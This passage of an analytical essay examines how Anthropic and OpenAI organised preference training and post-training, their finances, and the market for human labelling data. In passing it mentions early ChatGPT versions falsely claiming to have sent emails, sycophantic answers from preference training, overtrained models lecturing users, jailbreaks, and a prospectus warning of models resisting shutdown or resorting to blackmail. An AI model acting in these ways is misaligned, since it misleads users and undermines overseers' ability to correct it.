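Models therefore supplied 57% of the comparisons. They made more than four times as many harmlessness judgements as people had made in the earlier project, and nobody had to be paid for them. The method also saves time when a lab changes its definition of harmful. A lab using RLHF has to write new instructions and pay workers to judge thousands of answers again, while a lab using Constitutional AI can edit a sentence and rerun the judge, which takes some computation.

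Anthropic still needed people to make every helpfulness comparison, and the process started with a helpful model that had already been trained with RLHF. Workers at the data vendor Surge AI made another 18,409 comparisons for testing. Anthropic also saved only on judgements that a language model could already make reasonably well in 2022, and such models were better at recognising obvious insults and crimes than subtle errors in expert work.

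In those tests, workers found the new models less harmful than the RLHF ones at any level of helpfulness. Part of the improvement came about because the researchers now asked workers to prefer an answer that explained its objections over one that dodged the question. With too much training, the model lectured people or attached phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies.

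Constitutional AI served Anthropic's research and commercial goals without requiring a trade-off between them. Researchers wanted to know whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems, which is the central question of scalable oversight. The business wanted an assistant that refused fewer requests and cost less to train.

### How Anthropic divides the work

Anthropic sorts its research into three areas. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" covers training methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, which the company says are often economically valuable. "Alignment science" tries to determine whether those methods worked, including through interpretability and by deliberately trying to make models misbehave. Preference training belongs to alignment capabilities, the area closest to the product. Problems with no near-term customer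 mostly belong to alignment science.

In the early years, the same people worked across these areas. The 2021 paper has 22 authors, and the two that followed in 2022 have 31 and 51. Six of the seven founders worked on the first two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is an author of all three, so a researcher with a complaint about training could take it to someone who had worked on the experiments.

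The company has since become more specialized. Askell went on to lead work on Claude's character, which is part of fine-tuning, the stage of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science. Anthropic has also recruited people from OpenAI's safety and training teams, including Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, citing the company's share prospectus. Without a breakdown into alignment science, fine-tuning and product staff, that total doesn't show whether safety research has grown as fast as the company.

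### Revenue and compute in the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Readers can use it to partly check the argument that revenue would pay for safety research.

For most of Anthropic's history, revenue fell far short of costs. Daily Sabah reports sales of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The company's operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, nearly eight times its revenue. Investors covered the difference. Customers mattered in those years mainly because they persuaded investors that larger sales would follow.

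This changed in the first half of 2026. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Tom's Hardware estimated the last two rows from the filing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
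| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

After the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66% of its revenue, or almost $11 billion. That was well above the estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, although salaries and other costs still left an operating loss of $693 million. By 2026, customers could therefore plausibly pay for the frontier models the founders had wanted for safety research.

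How much of that money went to safety research is unclear. The breakdown by Tom's Hardware has no line for safety research or human data, and other accounts of the filing do not mention one either. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and does not disclose the split. The $5.93 billion covers both interpretability experiments and training the next Claude, and training probably costs much more.

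Research also competes with customers for processors. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute available, so each processor it sets aside for research costs it sales. It still set aside about two-thirds of its compute for research. But most of the people using that compute may be improving future products, and only an internal breakdown could show whether alignment researchers get what they ask for.

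### The dropped pledge and the argument about customers

In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise publicly that it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. The promise became part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

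The company's reason was that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry, according to the blogger eido-askayo (2026) in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*. The policy now requires Risk Reports every three to six months instead of the old pledge, and allows for outside review.

This follows from the founders' original argument, since a lab that stops while its rivals continue will soon be studying outdated models. It also removes the pledge when commercial pressure is greatest, with a competitor close behind. Under a fixed rule, safety staff could block a model by showing that it had crossed a line, but now they have to persuade managers. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026), the company tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough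 to release.

Some critics think the company had betrayed people's trust earlier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. An impression is weaker evidence than a written commitment, but people who joined for safety reasons may have relied on it.

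Staff have made similar complaints. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026) reports that Hubinger supported him while still leading alignment science. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but said current models posed little risk. In response, Anthropic cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, which still describes when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. Safety researchers at Anthropic evidently have considerable freedom to criticize the company in public, but that does not mean they can stop a release.

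Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down. He complains that it mentions extreme risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, so that Anthropic can sound like a normal company. His criticism is stronger on emphasis than on disclosure. CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), found that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risk, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. But companies going public routinely list everything that could go wrong, and a warning that AI *could* threaten humanity is much milder than Hubinger's estimate.

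Anthropic argues that business and safety don't conflict, because customers want models they can control. A company that lets Claude work on its code or handle its records has good reason to avoid a model that ignores instructions or breaks into other systems. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and revenue. The early papers offer limited support for this argument, since people preferred the better-aligned models in repeated tests.

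The argument is strongest for faults that customers can see and would have to pay for. It is weaker for unnoticed mistakes in a confident answer, and weaker still for a disaster that would mostly harm people who had never used Claude. Anthropic expects that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' account of the filing. A business customer choosing between Claude and a rival model has little reason to pay extra to make such an incident less likely.

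## ChatGPT and the growth of OpenAI's post-training organization

At OpenAI, preference training moved from the alignment team to an organisation that prepares products for release. The group that used InstructGPT's method to build ChatGPT worked under John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley, describes the group as the company's reinforcement learning team. Schulman was one of InstructGPT's 20 authors, but he had specialised in reinforcement learning since graduate school and turned to language models only after GPT-3.

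### From answering questions to chatting

Schulman had worked on WebGPT, a system that answered questions with the help of web searches. In a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he explained that this led to chat because people who get an answer usually want to ask a follow-up question, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant. His group therefore started work on a conversational assistant, using GPT-3.5, which had finished its initial training in early 2022. They soon found that it was good at helping with code. Browsing turned out to matter less, because the model already knew so much.

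For much of 2022, chat was a side project. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort focused on instruction-following models because those were the ones its customers used. When GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, OpenAI tried the instruction-following methods on it first. Some of the answers were amazing and others were "pretty unhinged", and people forgot about chat for a while. The group later combined the instruction and chat data to get the strengths of both.

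The training method hardly changed between InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT with a slightly different way of collecting data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with a model's suggestions to help them. OpenAI converted InstructGPT's data into dialogue and added it to these conversations. To train the reward model, it picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives for each, and had trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times.

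Schulman thought the chat format made human judgements more reliable. The task of completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" confused both raters and the model, whereas most people already had some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Chat models were also better at recognising their own limits. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model saying it could not do such things were enough to fix the problem, even for abilities that the examples did not cover. The fix addressed what alignment researchers would consider dishonesty and product managers would consider a bug.

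Some of ChatGPT's other faults came from preference training. Its answers were often long-winded, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. OpenAI also blamed over-optimisation, or training too long on the reward model's scores, and cited a 2022 paper on it by Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Schulman and Hilton studied this basic weakness of preference training in the same year that they used the method to build ChatGPT.

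### Why every release came to need post-training

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes a press account in which many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise that it had launched. Some who knew bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that by some estimates it had 100 million users in January, and that Microsoft was building the technology into Office and Bing.

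ChatGPT's success made preference training more important to OpenAI's business. Software developers could get good answers from a language model without this training by writing elaborate prompts with examples. Ordinary users would not do that, so OpenAI could hardly offer them a new model before training it to converse.

OpenAI could also repeat post-training far more often than it could train a new model from scratch. In March 2023 its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had released four or five versions of ChatGPT since December. According to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023), he said the newer versions were more factual and resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's rules) that had worked before. Millions of people were using the product, so OpenAI could find faults after each release and correct them in the next.

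The gains from this work could be large. In the 2024 interview, Patel put the latest GPT-4 about 100 points above the original on an Elo scale, the chess-style rating described earlier. Under the usual Elo formula, people comparing the two would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-100/400}}\approx 0.64$$

Schulman attributed most of the improvement to post-training, citing better data, more data, new kinds of human judgements and repeated rounds of release and data collection. As head of the team he had reason to emphasise its contribution, but OpenAI's organisation fits his account. Business Insider's *Meet Liam Fedus, the person responsible for getting OpenAI's new products out* (2024) called post-training an "essential chokepoint" through which products had to pass before reaching the public.

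### Who moved and who was hired

OpenAI credited 87 people with ChatGPT. The first 12 are probably the core group, because Schulman and Barret Zoph come first, the next ten are in alphabetical order, and then a separate sequence starts. Only two of the 12, Schulman and Hilton, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Seven more of its co-authors appear further down the list. Alignment researchers clearly helped, but most of the core group had not worked on InstructGPT.

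The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are more informative because they include job titles. They list 23 core contributors under a single heading, "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment," and six of them were InstructGPT authors.

| Person | Background | Job on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe | Leaders of the alignment team behind InstructGPT | Alignment co-leads |
| Long Ouyang | Reflection team and InstructGPT | Led collection of instruction-following data |
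| Carroll Wainwright | InstructGPT | Led the infrastructure for that data |
| Chong Zhang | InstructGPT | Co-led refusals and model safety |
| John Schulman | Reinforcement learning and InstructGPT | Overall lead |
| Barret Zoph | Not an InstructGPT author | Overall training lead |
| Liam Fedus | Google Brain; joined OpenAI in 2022 | Led the "data flywheel" |
| Luke Metz | Joined OpenAI in 2022 | Infrastructure lead |

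William Fedus was in charge of the data flywheel, a loop in which people's use of a product provides data for improving it. According to The Org's *William Fedus*, he left Google in July 2022 and started at OpenAI in September, about two months before ChatGPT's launch.

Leike and Ouyang brought knowledge from the alignment team, but the credits do not show whether either formally joined post-training. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, says in its profile *Jan Leike* that Leike was involved in InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4. He then co-led Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling much more capable systems.

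### Four leaders in about a year

Schulman co-led post-training from 2022 to 2024, according to his own Stanford HAI biography, *John Schulman*. Wccftech's *OpenAI loses another founder to Amazon backed Anthropic* says he took over only after Leike resigned in May 2024. The accounts probably differ because Schulman took on a separate alignment job then. After he left, the team's leadership changed quickly.

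| Leader | Time in charge | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman, as co-lead | 2022 to August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Barret Zoph | August to September 2024 | A start-up led by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer |
| Liam Fedus | Autumn 2024 to March 2025 | A materials science start-up |
| Max Schwarzer | In charge by August 2025 | |

Business Insider reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's post-training team had had three leaders in six months, and linked the turnover to power struggles at the company. It described months of disagreement over how to balance safety and commercial work, but did not know why Zoph had left. Zoph and Fedus also had other possible reasons to leave. Zoph left alongside Murati and later joined her company. Fedus had trained as a physicist and wanted to apply AI to materials. McKay reported in *OpenAI’s Post-Training Head Liam Fedus Departs to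 Launch AI-Powered Materials Science Startup* that OpenAI planned to invest in Fedus's venture, so the parting was probably friendly.

The changes in leadership suggest what kind of researcher OpenAI wanted in the job. None of Schulman's successors co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The reasoning research behind o1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers, was mainly capability work. OpenAI credits Fedus among that research's leaders and Schwarzer among its foundational contributors.

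Post-training had also expanded well beyond making a chatbot polite. A recent OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, describes a team that makes "the frontier agents OpenAI ships", which write software, operate computers and coordinate with one another. Factuality and instruction-following, the main concerns of the InstructGPT project, are now two of many areas of post-training work.

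### The Human Data team

Collecting and managing human judgements became a large part of the work. On GPT-4, at least eight of the 23 core contributors did this work, including two product managers and an operations manager. Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, led them. The company later had a Human Data team with its own engineers, researchers and programme managers.

The team's work begins with a request from researchers. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* describes a manager who finds out what the researchers need, writes instructions, tests whether the trainers understand them and checks the results. Outside vendors supply some of the labour. The team also generates synthetic data and collects "product-embedded signals", which presumably include users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its engineers build the software for gathering feedback, labelling data and testing models,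 and connect it to the systems that train models.

Human Data works with all of OpenAI's research teams. Its trainers have included specialists in mathematics, science, programming, art and safety, and they have judged video and audio as well as text. A safety team can use these people and tools without assembling its own, whereas InstructGPT's researchers had to recruit and train their own contractors.

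OpenAI describes this work in terms of both alignment and product development. In its advertisement for engineers, it says that models which "deeply understand and reflect human preferences" are a key part of its mission, and it wants applicants who care about safety, reliability and usefulness. The programme manager's signals are supposed to improve OpenAI's models and "advance their applications". Applicants may be interested in "broader topics like safety", but should enjoy operational work.

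This mixture is not necessarily deceptive, since better feedback serves both aims. But trainers' time is limited, and a video product and a test for dangerous capabilities may need the same specialists in the same week. None of the advertisements identifies who would decide which project gets them, and that person would have considerable power over OpenAI's safety research.

### Schulman's two jobs

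In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, resigned. According to Gulf News, the company said the team's work would continue in its research unit and under Schulman, who received the new title of head of alignment science. A spokesperson told CIO Dive that Schulman's role had expanded. He therefore had to prepare models for release while overseeing research on problems that might arise only with future models.

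The same month, OpenAI (2024) appointed him to a new Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board. He served with four other technical and policy experts and four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Schulman's new role is roughly what the influence reading predicts. He had led OpenAI's most successful product, and now he led its alignment science and advised its board. He had also been involved in the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave when the wishes of users, developers, the company and the rest of humanity conflict. InstructGPT's researchers had put off deciding which requests a model should refuse. The Model Spec addressed that question for models that millions of people used.

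Schulman's views on preference training show how the product job could shape a leader's sense of what was urgent. He told Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe" because the model is only trying to write a message that a person will like, but he acknowledged that current methods might not be good enough for higher-stakes uses. If human-level AI arrived much sooner than expected, he would want to slow training and deployment, perhaps in coordination with other companies. When Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for during such a pause, Schulman said he did not have a good answer.

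Schulman resigned in early August 2024, about three weeks before the committee's 90 days were up, and joined Anthropic. In a note to colleagues, he said he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic*, 2024). He denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research and praised its leaders' commitment to investing in it (Dataconomy, 2024). Altman responded warmly, calling him "a deep thinker about product and society" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, 2024).

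Read literally, the note is some evidence for absorption, because OpenAI's head of alignment science thought he could concentrate on alignment better elsewhere. But the obstacle may have been management, since anyone running two teams has little time for experiments, and people who resign often avoid criticising their employer. He also did not stay at Anthropic for long. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that he was leaving to join Murati's start-up, so a wish to work on alignment at a safety-minded company can explain only part of his career.

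### The Model Behavior team moves into post-training

OpenAI's Model Behavior research group, which had about 14 people, shaped the personality of ChatGPT and the company's other models. In August 2025, OpenAI told staff in a memo that the group would join post-training and report to Schwarzer. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) reports that TechCrunch saw the memo and OpenAI confirmed the change. Joanne Jang, who had founded the group, left it to start a team that would invent ways for people to work with AI.

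The move fits a wider policy. In *Leadership updates* (March 2025), OpenAI had told its chief research officer, Mark Chen, to "tightly integrate research and product development". There is a good practical argument for putting the two groups together. Researchers who study a model's personality can do little about it if they see the model only after training, but they can prevent problems earlier if they work with the people who choose the data and rewards. The Next Web reported that Chen later made a similar argument for bringing safety staff into research, in a reorganisation that also expanded the title of Mia Glaese, a senior research leader.

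A team responsible for a popular product risks giving users too much of what they like, which can include flattery. InstructGPT was already too agreeable. An independent group could argue for a less pleasing model without being responsible for the next launch. Once the group is part of post-training, its members need Schwarzer's support to make that case.

OpenAI's later recruitment for this work suggests that user demand strongly influences it. An advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* places a Personality and Model Behavior team under post-training. The team's researchers try to learn how each user would like ChatGPT to behave, so that they can make models that "feel uniquely tailored". They also study emotional intelligence and how models can interact thoughtfully with people, which leaves some room to ask whether a user's preferences are good for them. Their findings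 go into products with hundreds of millions of users, far more than InstructGPT's researchers could reach.

### Influence over models, and over the research agenda

Post-training gave people with alignment experience direct influence over what OpenAI shipped. On GPT-4, they led the collection of instruction data and co-led work on refusals. They had less control over the post-training organisation itself. It seems to have grown mainly through new hires and transfers from other parts of OpenAI, although the company has not published headcounts that could settle this. A small alignment team may have lost its central position while keeping most of its staff.

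Compute is harder to judge. In 2024 Schulman called the split of compute between initial training and post-training "pretty lopsided", with most going to initial training, and expected post-training's share to rise. How much a larger share would help safety researchers depends on whether they can use it for their own experiments. Reporting lines increasingly led towards the product. When Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026, he reported to Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of its applications, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

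Because the team worked on models just before release, it could delay them. Schulman said the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were clearly not ready for the public in 2022, and OpenAI did not release the model until March 2023. But hallucinations and erratic answers would have hurt sales as well as safety, so the delay is weak evidence of the team's influence. Safety staff outside the project had much less say over ChatGPT, since some did not know it had launched. Helen Toner, a former board member, has said Altman did not tell the board about the launch either.

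Most of the difficult problems that post-training researchers still had to work on were ones users already had. In January 2025, Schulman and Zoph gave a talk on the history of ChatGPT. The abstract, in Stanford HAI's *John Schulman and Barret Zoph* (2025), lists ethical considerations, factual accuracy and better understanding of conversational context among the field's open problems. Schulman was at Anthropic by then, and his biography lists scalable oversight among his interests there.

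## What labs spent on human data

Labs buy much of their human data from vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI. The vendors are private and the labs do not list human data separately in their accounts, so none of the figures below is audited. They come from the companies themselves, from journalists with sources or leaked documents, and from outsiders' estimates.

### Early contracts with Scale AI and Sama

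Scale AI supplied the human judgements for OpenAI's 2019 experiments with GPT-2. *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, Scale's own account of the job, reports about 5,000 judgements an hour, each returned in under 30 minutes so that the model could keep learning from fresh ones. At that speed, Scale could not have several people label the same item, as is usual, so it hid test items with known answers among the real ones to catch careless workers.

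Scale's account doesn't include a price, but the sums were probably small. OpenAI's largest dataset in those experiments had 60,000 judgements. If each took a minute, the whole set would have taken 1,000 hours and cost $15,000 at $15 an hour, before Scale's fee.

The next known contracts were larger and had a different purpose. Perrigo reported in Time (*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, 2023) that OpenAI had signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. OpenAI started sending Sama tens of thousands of snippets of text in November 2021, according to an extract from his article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Workers read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. The lowest-paid earned between $1.32 and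 $1.44 an hour after tax.

OpenAI used the Sama labels to build a content filter for ChatGPT, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). The labels were not preference comparisons, and their use in a filter makes the Sama contracts the clearest case of product safety spending among the purchases described here.

### Llama 2 and the price of a million comparisons

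The quantities grew quickly. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the model, which it released in July 2023. That was almost nine times as many as Anthropic had used for its first preference-trained assistant. Workers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately and trained a reward model on each. New comparisons arrived in weekly batches so that Meta could update the reward models as the language model changed.

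Meta did not publish the cost, but a rough estimate needs only the number of comparisons *N*, the hourly wage *w*, the minutes per comparison *t* and the share *m* of the bill that the vendor keeps:

$$C=\frac{N\times w\times t/60}{1-m}$$

If workers earned $30 an hour, took two to ten minutes over each comparison, and received two-thirds of what Meta paid, each comparison would have cost Meta $1.50 to $7.50, and the whole set $2.1 million to $10.6 million. The vendor Surge AI was paying roughly that wage by 2025, so $30 may be too high for 2023. At the wages Sama paid in Kenya, the same calculation gives a total of only $100,000 to $500,000.

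Touvron and colleagues report that the initial training of the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia's A100 processors. At $1 to $2 an hour, that would have cost $3.3 million to $6.6 million. At the $30 wage, the comparisons could have cost between a third and three times as much as the initial training.

Meta spent this money without giving its safety staff a secure position. In November 2023, four months after releasing Llama 2, it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. The team had worked on product safety problems, such as bias in Meta's systems, rather than alignment. Its members may have gained influence over models by working beside the people who trained them, but they no longer had a separate team. Meta kept buying human data, including data about safety, so a large labelling budget is poor evidence that a safety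 team is doing well.

### Vendor revenue since ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, labs needed people who could judge a chatbot's answers, and the vendors who supplied them grew rapidly. Scale AI, founded in 2016, was already known for labelling images for self-driving cars. Its main rival in preference data was Surge AI. Edwin Chen, a data scientist, founded Surge after being dismayed by the quality of the labels he received at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Surge recruited more selectively and paid better than Scale, according to The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025).

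Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment company. Early the next year, Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers to help teach chatbots to code. When the engineers complained about missing pay from Scale, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, decided to work with the labs directly.

Revenue estimates disagree even for 2024. *Feeding the machine* gives Scale's reported revenue as $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put it above $1.4 billion. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting. Private companies often quote annualized revenue, which is one month's sales multiplied by 12 and, for a growing company, is well above what it earned over the year. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates Surge's annualized revenue in 2024 at $1.2 billion, mostly from about a dozen labs.

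Mercor's reported revenue varies widely with the measure used. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reported that in November 2026 Foody announced annualized revenue of $3 billion, based on $250 million of sales in the latest month. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025.

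| Period | Scale AI | Surge AI | Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $870 million (reported) or over $1.4 billion (estimated) | $1.2 billion, annualized (estimated) | At most a few tens of millions (estimated from later growth) |
| 2025 | $2 billion (reported forecast) | $1.4 billion (reported, source unclear) | $361 million (calculated from reported documents) |
| First half of 2026 | No figure | No figure | $614 million (reported from documents) |
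| November 2026 | No figure | No figure | $3 billion, annualized (company-stated) |

Surge's 2025 figure comes from *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), which does not give a source. Kourabi and Patel thought Surge's annualized revenue was closer to $1 billion. There is no reliable series of figures for 2022 and 2023, when the labs were first building chatbots and Mercor barely existed.

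Mercor's sales figures are gross, so they include the money it passes on to its contractors, reportedly 60–70% of the total, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. They overstate the size of Mercor's own business but correctly measure what customers spend. About 91% of its sales in the first half of 2026, or about $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

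Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge rough estimates of over $10 billion for the labs' total spending on training data in 2025. The three vendor revenue figures for 2025 in the table add up to less than $4 billion, even if Scale met its forecast and its sales to customers other than labs are counted. Smaller vendors add only a few hundred million. Handshake AI, for example, reached annualized revenue of $150 million that November. The labs' own data staff and direct contractors could account for some of the remaining $6 billion, but investors in data companies also have an incentive to think the market is large.

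### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. The payment was several times the combined revenue of Scale, Surge and Mercor in the previous year. Meta was buying shares and people as well as access to a supplier, so the payment should not be included in a series of data spending. According to Kourabi and Patel, the Scale employees who moved to Meta were mostly leaders, but some came from the safety and evaluations teams.

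Other labs worried that a company partly owned by Meta would learn what they were training their models to do. A supplier asked for thousands of medical conversations, for example, can infer a good deal about the customer's next product. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Google reportedly planned to leave too.

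OpenAI's spokesperson said Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI had already been looking for vendors with more specialized expertise. This may be true, since Forbes had reported that OpenAI was winding down the work months earlier. But OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had signalled just after the deal that the company meant to keep working with Scale. OpenAI's need for experts and its concern about Meta were both reasons to move away from Scale, so it is hard to tell how much difference the deal made.

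Scale's competitors gained business almost immediately. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that former Scale customers might explain part of Mercor's growth from $100 million of annualized revenue in March to more than $450 million in September. That September, Scale's interim chief executive said the company still worked with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By July 2026, Scale was promoting its applications for businesses and governments alongside its data in its announcement of a new chief executive (Scale AI, 2026).

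In March 2026, a security breach at Mercor put customers and contractors at risk and led Meta to suspend work with the company indefinitely. If a lab's safety researchers rely on the same vendors for their experiments, a vendor's change of ownership or data breach can interrupt their research too, regardless of what they think of its work.

### Did labelling cost more than computation?

Zhu and Kang made the best-known attempt to compare the costs of human data and compute in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as marginal compute, meaning the processors for a model's final training run. They left out the cost of building data centres and of earlier research.

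One estimate compares spending on data labelling with spending on computing by taking the ratio of two totals. The first is the estimated revenue of major labelling vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The second is the reported cost of training top models released in 2024, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large.

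The labelling total covers more than the computing total. It is based on vendor revenue, which includes work for customers whose models are not on the list. Google, for example, bought data from both Scale and Surge, but none of the six models is Google's. The labelling total also includes data for failed experiments, for models that had not yet been released and for Scale's customers outside language models. The computing total counts only one successful run per model. If a lab trained ten trial versions before the final one and bought new human data for each, the labelling total would include all the data, but the computing total would leave out the ten trial runs.

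A wider measure of research costs gives a very different ratio. In 2024, Scale's reported revenue and the estimate for Surge came to about $2.07 billion, from customers across the industry. OpenAI alone spent $7.81 billion on research and development that year. The two largest vendors' revenue was equal to about 27% of that one lab's research spending, which also covered salaries, experiments and other costs. Zhu and Kang's comparison was explicitly with final runs, so their "3.1 times" does not mean that labs spent three times as much on people as on processors.

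Other errors lower the estimate. Vendor revenue leaves out the people labs hire directly, and Zhu and Kang may have used low figures for some vendors. Using Kourabi and Patel's figure for Scale instead of $870 million would raise the two vendors' total by about a quarter.

Their growth figures are much weaker. Zhu and Kang calculated that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. If total vendor revenue had really grown 88-fold, Scale and Surge could have taken in only about $24 million between them in 2023:

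$$\frac{\$2.07\ \text{billion}}{88}\approx \$24\ \text{million}$$

That is implausible for two established companies, one of which was valued at nearly $14 billion the following year. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that the factor of 88 is largely due to Mercor, which had grown from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue faster than any company before it. Mercor was too small to raise the vendors' combined revenue that much, so the 88 may be some kind of average of their separate growth rates. Most of Mercor's growth also came too late. By Foody's count, its annualized revenue was still about $1 million in August 2024 and reached $100 million only in March 2025.

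Zhu and Kang also applied their argument to two models whose developers had published details of their training. Both examples depend on an assumed price of $100 per piece of data.

| Model | Training examples | Data cost at $100 each | Reported compute | Ratio | Price at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 | $3.57 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 | $0.60 |

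As the last column shows, data would still cost more than compute in both cases even if Zhu and Kang's price were ten times too high. However, they priced the MiniMax data as though people had labelled all of it, when some may have come from another model or from existing problem sets. The compute costs also cover only the last stage of training, not the models the developers started from.

The Llama 2 estimate above avoids some of these problems because the comparisons and the processors belong to the same project. Even at a single assumed wage, though, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.2. Zhu and Kang were right that human data had become a significant cost of making a new model and that people who track AI progress should track it, but their figures do not establish that it was the main cost.

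### OpenAI's data budget

A comparison within one company would be better, and OpenAI's figures come closest to allowing one. According to financial documents obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and reported by TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Of the 2025 total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI. The reported figures do not separate human data or safety research from other research and development spending.

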